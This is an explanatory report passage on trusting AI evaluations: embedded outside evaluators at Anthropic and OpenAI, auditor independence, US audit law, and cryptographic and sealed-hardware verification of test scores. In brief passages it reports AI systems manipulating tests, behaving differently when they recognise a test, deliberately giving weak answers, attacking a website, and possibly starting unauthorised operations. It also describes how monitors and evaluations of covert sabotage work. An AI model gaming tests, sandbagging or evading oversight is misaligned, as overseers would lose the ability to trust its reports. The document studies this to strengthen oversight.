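The companies may also have a stake in the scores. RNWY's *AI Agent Reputation* warns that a score means less if the company behind it has a business relationship with the agent. RNWY both registers and scores agents, and it invites their builders to sign up with the slogan "Build reputation. Get more work." A company that wants builders to register more agents has a reason not to disappoint them with low scores, though this doesn't show that RNWY's scores are biased.

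Outsiders can check these companies more easily than they can check Yelp, because the ratings are public. If a company also publishes its formula, as Quicknode does and RNWY says it does, anyone can recompute a score and see whether the company made an exception for a customer. Rival companies can score the same agents from the same data. But no one can tell from the registry whether a reviewer with an old account and a varied history ever used the agent.

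## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside evaluators work on site with unreleased models, training records and internal tests. These evaluators can check claims that outsiders previously had to take on trust, but only because the company they are assessing gives them access.

Both companies had promised this in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, vowed to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Shortly before he did so, details had emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

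### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments.

Six METR employees work at Anthropic, which supplies their equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove sensitive details. METR takes no money from AI companies. No American law yet requires Anthropic to keep METR on site.

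Anthropic also works with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the Accenture arrangement as an example of an evaluation that the AI company commissions and pays for.

### What METR found and what it could print

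Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

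METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, a year's worth of research takes about 6.1 months, compared with six months at exactly double speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, because it matched the company's central estimate, but an outsider could see how misleading it was only by reading the private report.

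In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to reveal whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

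The table shows readers roughly how much evidence is missing, but not whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, and nobody outside the two organisations can test that.

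METR's reviews have also affected what Anthropic tells the public. In May 2026, METR published its original review of an earlier risk report and an updated version, with an appendix describing the differences. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed a separate subject with each. The table draws on the terms Transluce published and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

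| Assessor | Subject | Material it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety research group | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models | Monitoring and debugging of training | The models' internal activity |
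| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Transluce gives the most detail about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

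Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

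The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. If it found that the internal model deceived people more often than a released one, it could tell the committee but not the public. Published results will therefore cover only models that outsiders can already test to some extent.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six from Apollo Research to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in records it was allowed to see. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it formally.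 If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable finding, which would leave readers unable to check the criticism.

Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence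 of independence.

### Less than an employee sees

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

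Employees can point outside evaluators to problems the evaluators wouldn't have thought to look for. But employees may decide not to speak if the company will know they did.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the company's pledge to the White House, but not the stronger promise Altman made in September.

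Some earlier tests were more limited. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to examine them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

The companies argue that they can't publish everything an evaluator needs. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show this material to outside experts and have them publish reasoned conclusions.

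Many evaluators also want access inside AI companies. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them. The danger can also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model.

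Some evidence suggests that inside access helps. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that could withstand a serious effort to shut them down. An evaluator with access only to the public products would have had little basis for either conclusion.

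Evaluators with access still have to work out what to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra wants them to publish more of the evidence, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. Anthropic's redactions in November made that harder.

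### How independent is METR?

METR is funded mainly by donations from sources including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, but accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. It says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its assessments.

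SE Gyges disputes METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges adds that the free tokens METR receives would cost it millions of dollars to buy, and that refusing cash therefore doesn't make it financially independent.

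Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. The donation rule on METR's website covers companies' employees, while Gyges's complaint is about their investors.

Gyges's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's friendships, is that Anthropic can end METR's access and METR knows it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees.

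Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic after such a public promise, and METR could disclose the expulsion. But a company can also end an evaluator's access by not inviting it back. OpenAI's pilots expire on their own, and the details of Transluce's planned second assessment in early 2027 are not final. An evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, even if it is never paid.

In its November reports, METR criticised Anthropic's public wording and questioned whether the company had already crossed its own threshold, which is some evidence against this worry. But the reports are not a very hard test, because a finding of rapid acceleration partly supported the company's position. Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A better test would be a finding that delayed a profitable model.

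### Rules for who may audit and who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and that people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction observe a cooling-off period. Without one, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient, and a former employee may end up checking their own work. OpenAI's protocol for its four assessors also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

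The proposal includes standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less. It also ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company gives them, while those at the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

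Kalkar and colleagues set out more specific financial rules. Evaluators should not assess a company in which they or their immediate family own shares. Evaluation organisations should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, because a lucrative consulting contract could depend on a favourable report. The United States imposed similar limits on financial auditors in 2002.

Their most ambitious proposal would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. It would work as follows:

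1. A law would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance.
2. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and would inspect samples of their work.
3. A separately governed administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund.
4. If the company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.
5. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

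This arrangement combines the Gujarat reforms, including the repeat tests that Gujarat's regulator later left out, with a way to settle disputes over access. It also avoids the weakness of issuer-pays ratings. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not earn a clean result by withholding documents.

Kalkar and colleagues model the fees on those that finance the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This precedent offers limited reassurance, because the fees pay for the supervisor while listed companies still hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a supervisor of this kind for AI auditors. On its own, it would punish bad audits but leave auditors with a motive to please the client.

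Assigning evaluators would also help less while there are so few of them. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing close social ties between evaluators and AI company staff, and shared views about which risks matter. Choosing evaluators at random from such a small group would not change that. AI companies would also have to give people they had not approved access to some of their most valuable secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the qualifying body run security checks and that evaluators who leak lose their status.

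### What American law requires

By December 2026, several states had passed laws on outside verification of AI, but none had stopped companies from choosing their own evaluators. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey, except for the entry on the White House accord.

| Measure | Must companies have an outside assessment? | Who selects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026 | No | The company, if it wants one. A state agency certifies evaluators that apply |
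| Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026 | No, it is a pilot | The state approves up to five evaluators, and companies decide whether to take part |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers | Apparently the company, since no authority assigns auditors |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Only as a voluntary pledge | The company |
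| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for very large developers | The Commerce Department would license evaluators, but the survey mentions no assignment |

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the companies. If an auditor can earn most of its income from one developer's audit fees and still count as independent, the law will repeat the problem credit rating agencies had.

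In Connecticut, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer but also makes a lenient verdict more valuable to them. Requiring evaluators to have a state licence doesn't stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The SEC officially recognised the credit rating agencies, and issuers still chose among them.

The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Those auditors might be expected to check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards, but the standards are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

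Congress has passed none of the federal bills. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would apply to Anthropic among other companies. It would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold would make the evaluator's judgement unusually important.

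The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal closest to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

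## Proving that a test was run as stated without trusting whoever ran it

An evaluator such as METR can examine an AI company's secrets, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. Researchers are working on ways for a company to prove a test result to people who trust neither the company nor the evaluator.

Suppose an AI company runs a test of 10,000 questions on its own machines and announces that its model got 85% right. Nobody outside the company can see the model. The company could have invented some of the answers, secretly used a bigger model, or marked generously. To convince outsiders, it can let them re-run a random sample of the questions, run the test on sealed hardware, or publish a mathematical proof that it ran the computation as stated.

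### Sixty random checks

To allow spot checks, the company first publishes hashes of the model, the questions, the settings and the marking program. It then runs the test and publishes a hash that covers all 10,000 answers. If it builds that hash as a tree, as certificate logs do, it can later reveal one answer and prove that the answer was in the original set. Someone else then picks 60 questions at random. The company reveals its answers to those questions, and a checker runs the model on the same questions and compares the results.

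If the model really scored 80%, the company had to falsify 500 answers, or 5% of them, to report 85%. Each random check has a 95% chance of landing on an honest answer. The chance that all 60 do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the checker catches at least one false answer about 95% of the time. Sixty checks would work about as well on a test of a million questions, because only the share of false answers matters.

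Small lies are much harder to catch.

| Share of answers that are false | Chance that 60 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |

The company must not be able to predict the sample. For convenience, some systems calculate the sample from the company's own published hash. A dishonest company can then falsify some answers, see which questions the checker would pick, and keep making trivial changes to get a new hash until the sample misses every false answer. With 5% of answers false, this takes about 22 attempts on average. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, timed this attack on their own system, which samples parts of a model's computation instead of questions. One attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with the small model GPT-2, and at that speed 22 attempts take about a quarter of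 a second.

The random choice therefore has to come from outside the company, after the company has committed itself. It can come from an auditor or a public source that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The company must also be limited to one commitment per test, or it could register hundreds and keep whichever one came out best on the sample.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

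The same model can answer the same question differently on a second run, even with identical settings. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent this, traces much of the problem to rounding. Computers round long numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0 because the 1 is rounded away. A server may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change one word of the answer and, as a result, every word after it.

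A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. For AI systems that carry out several steps, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes re-running a step several times and comparing the median difference with a threshold. It acknowledges that two checkers can still reach opposite verdicts when the difference is near the threshold, and that more re-runs don't resolve the disagreement. If a step used live information from the internet, the checker can only re-run it with the value the company recorded, and can't show that the company recorded it truthfully.

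Results are better when the checker also knows the random numbers the model used to choose its words. *DiFR* (2025) replays a model's work with the same random numbers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that this method can distinguish a heavily compressed model from the advertised one almost perfectly.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than rounding, because a checker can't re-run a model without having it. An evaluator with access like METR's could re-run it, but the public couldn't. One workaround is to record the whole computation and reveal only small random parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that recording the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full mathematical proof with a 7-billion-parameter model. But each check reveals some of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a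 company with a secret model could not allow many checks.

Lim and Yong's system proves mathematically that sampled parts of a model's computation were run as stated. They divided the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. That took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the other 161 pieces was false, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach 95%. Sampling works well on test answers because a cheat has to falsify many of them to move the score much, but one false piece of a computation may be enough to change an answer.

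Song's design has a similar weakness when used for tests. It is meant to show customers that they got the model they paid for, and it can check replies without revealing the model. At its default settings, the guarantee allows a provider to replace just under half of the tokens (word fragments) in every reply. A provider that switches to a cheaper model would normally change far more than that, but on a multiple-choice test, changing one letter can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the computation needed for the proof rises almost in proportion.

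### Running the test inside a sealed chip

Some processors can set aside an enclave, a protected area whose contents the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to run a test when the AI company won't show the auditor its model and the auditor won't show the company its questions:

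1. The enclave starts a publicly known program. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature. The company then sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the marking code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
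4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the marking code, and the enclave posts it to a transparency log.
5. When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks its hash against the log and attaches a signed statement to each reply.

A company that has the test questions can practise on them, or try 50 versions of its model and submit the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. If the questions are kept only by the auditor and inside the enclave, the company can't do either in private, and the log shows how many official attempts it made.

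Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Their enclave had to use an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the graphics chip. An attested score applies only to the exact version in the enclave, so a company would have to run the same compressed model for its customers or explain the difference.

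Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which slow the work far less. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the enclave reduced speed by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

The reader still has to trust the chip's maker, which holds the keys behind every attestation. In 2025, researchers broke the guarantees of several leading products by tampering with servers' memory. Makers including Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. That exclusion is serious here because the company being scored owns the machines.

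The company could rent an enclave in somebody else's data centre, but readers then have to trust the data centre's operator. In the prototype, Amazon both operated the data centre and made the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves to steal the model or the questions.

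### Checking a computation without repeating it

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the company says that table *W* times table *X* equals table *Y*. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks this by choosing a random column of numbers, *r*, and comparing *Y* × *r* with *W* × (*X* × *r*). For example:

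- *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *X* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company's *Y* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- The checker picks *r* = (3, 10). *X* × *r* is (75, 101), and multiplying *W* by that gives (277, 629).
- *Y* × *r* is also (277, 629), so the two sides match.
- If the company had changed the 22 to 23, *Y* × *r* would be (287, 629), and the check would fail.

The checker would miss that change only if the second number in *r* were zero. If the checker draws each number from a billion possibilities, the chance of this is one in a billion. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the check needs about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

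Freivalds's method requires the checker to see the tables, including the model's weights. Modern proof systems apply related random tests to numbers that the company has committed to but not revealed. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns only that a statement is true, such as that a model with this hash, given these questions, answered 85% of them correctly.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to build such a proof for a test score. They proved separately that the model had produced each answer, then bundled the proofs with a hash of the model. A customer who later doubted a reply could challenge the company to prove that it came from the same model. But the largest language model in their tests had only 250,000 parameters, and proving one new token took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving a 100-token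 answer would have taken 77 hours on one machine, although several machines could have shared the work.

By November 2026, researchers could do this with models of commercial size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports the lowest price, 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model. The FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

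| | South and colleagues, 2024 | FlashProve, 2026 | Solberg's Sable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 250,000 | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Speed of proving | 2,781 seconds for one new token | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | 0.7 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 2.7 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the model | Yes | Yes | No |

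At FlashProve's speed, a multiple-choice test with 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours to prove on one H100. That is practical for a test that helps decide whether to release a model, but proving every reply to every customer would take far too much computing, because each proof takes about 72 times as much as the answer. Sable's proofs take little computing partly because they don't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model completely, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download.

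Both systems prove the work of a converted model that differs slightly from the one people normally use, because their proofs need whole numbers and exact rounding rules. Sable's converted version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Test scores changed less than that figure suggests, with converted versions of two other models scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Still, a company that proves a score for the converted model but sells the original has not proved the original's score.

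By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not an essay. Solberg, who has a competing system, points out that FlashProve doesn't check how a model randomly chooses between words, and that someone could cut a reply short without the proof failing.

Anthropic has its own scores to defend, so it could benefit from a proof system that people trust. It has published the programs for making and checking proofs, so outsiders don't have to rely on its description. It also wrote one of the checkers in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

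### Public logs for models and scores

A proof or an attestation is easy to lose, or to withdraw once it becomes embarrassing. Recording it in a transparency log prevents both, and some of the parts needed to do this already exist.

A developer that releases a model for download can sign a hash of the files so users can tell whether anyone has altered them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. Signing helps much less with a secret model, because customers don't have the files to compare with the hash.

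The IETF has designed a more general system, in which anyone can register a signed statement about a product, such as a test score for a piece of software or an AI model, and get a receipt showing that the statement is in the log. The status page for IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows the work's progress.

| Record | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed model files | In use for some downloadable models |
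| Registry of AI agents' identities | ERC-8004's has been running since January |
| Registry of independent checks on agents' work | Part of ERC-8004, but with only an unofficial version known to be running |
| Log of attested test scores | A research design with a prototype |
| IETF's general design for logs of signed statements | Published in June |
| IETF's standard way for programs to use such logs | Approved and awaiting publication |
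| One IETF format for the receipts | Still under review, with a decision meeting due on 17 December |

An agent registry can tie a name to the key of whoever registered it, but the ERC-8004 registry doesn't establish which model the agent runs, so an owner could replace a good model with a cheap one and keep the name and ratings.

AI companies also face no pressure to log test scores like the pressure Chrome puts on certificate issuers by rejecting unlogged certificates. Unless the auditor keeps the questions secret, a company could run a test privately ten times and log only the best result.

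### A perfect proof of a bad test

South and colleagues acknowledged that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a judge model marks the answers, a proof can show that the judge gave each mark and that the company added the marks up correctly. But if the judge scores its own company's models 0.4 points too high, the proven score will still include that bias.

A proof about a test also doesn't show that customers get the model that took it. To show that, the company has to keep proving which model it is running after release, either with an attestation on every reply or by answering random challenges. Even then, a hash only identifies a particular set of weights and doesn't measure their quality. Song cites research on "hollow" models, which are nominally enormous but have weights so simple that running them takes hardly any computing. A company could commit to such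 a model and truthfully prove that the model wrote every reply.

The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 may do. If a model deliberately gives a weak answer to a question about making weapons, the hashes still match and the proof is still valid, because the model really gave that answer. Sealed hardware can't help either, because it protects the test only from the company. The company can also give the model different instructions during the test than in ordinary use, unless the proof covers those too.

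### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians recently accepted a result from an interested party without having to trust that party. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

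The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, without anyone having to follow the argument. The community confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted every step.

People had to judge whether the theorem was stated correctly, because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would have been worthless. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had examined it, so Alpöge couldn't choose an easier one to prove. Two programs confirmed that his theorem matched the library's version.

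AI also helped with the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports results that the MIT mathematician obtained with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written checker accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same result, so a mistake or a lie by Claude would have come to light, even though an Anthropic tool was helping to check an Anthropic proof.

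Lean can work this way because all proofs must pass through its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. But the kernel can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a flaw instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen one do so without being asked. Developers responded by writing more checkers, 36 of which now take part in a public comparison, and Breitner built one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. A false proof would have to fool every checker that people ran on it.

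### Which parts of a rating a machine can check

An AI company's test score combines several claims, and only some of them can get the same treatment as the Riemann proof.

| Claim | Can a small, public program check it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the record since publication | Yes, with hashes and a log |
| The score follows from the marks | Yes, by recalculating it, or with a proof if the marks are secret |
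| This model gave these answers | Yes, with a proof of a converted model, at many times the cost of running it |
| The answers are right | Only if the task has a definite answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass fixed tests |
| The company reported every attempt | No, unless an outsider controls access to the questions |
| The test measures what matters | No |
| The model will behave the same way in use | No |

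Checks like these would catch a site that rounds every average up, as Fandango did, but not false inputs such as Barclays' Libor submissions.

A test in which a model must prove theorems in Lean comes closest to being fully checkable, because anyone can verify the answers without trusting the company or a judge model. But a valid proof shows only that the theorem is true. Checking the work on the Riemann hypothesis in Lean doesn't reveal how much of it came from the AI and how much from Alpöge, and a company that wanted a higher score could have its mathematicians help.
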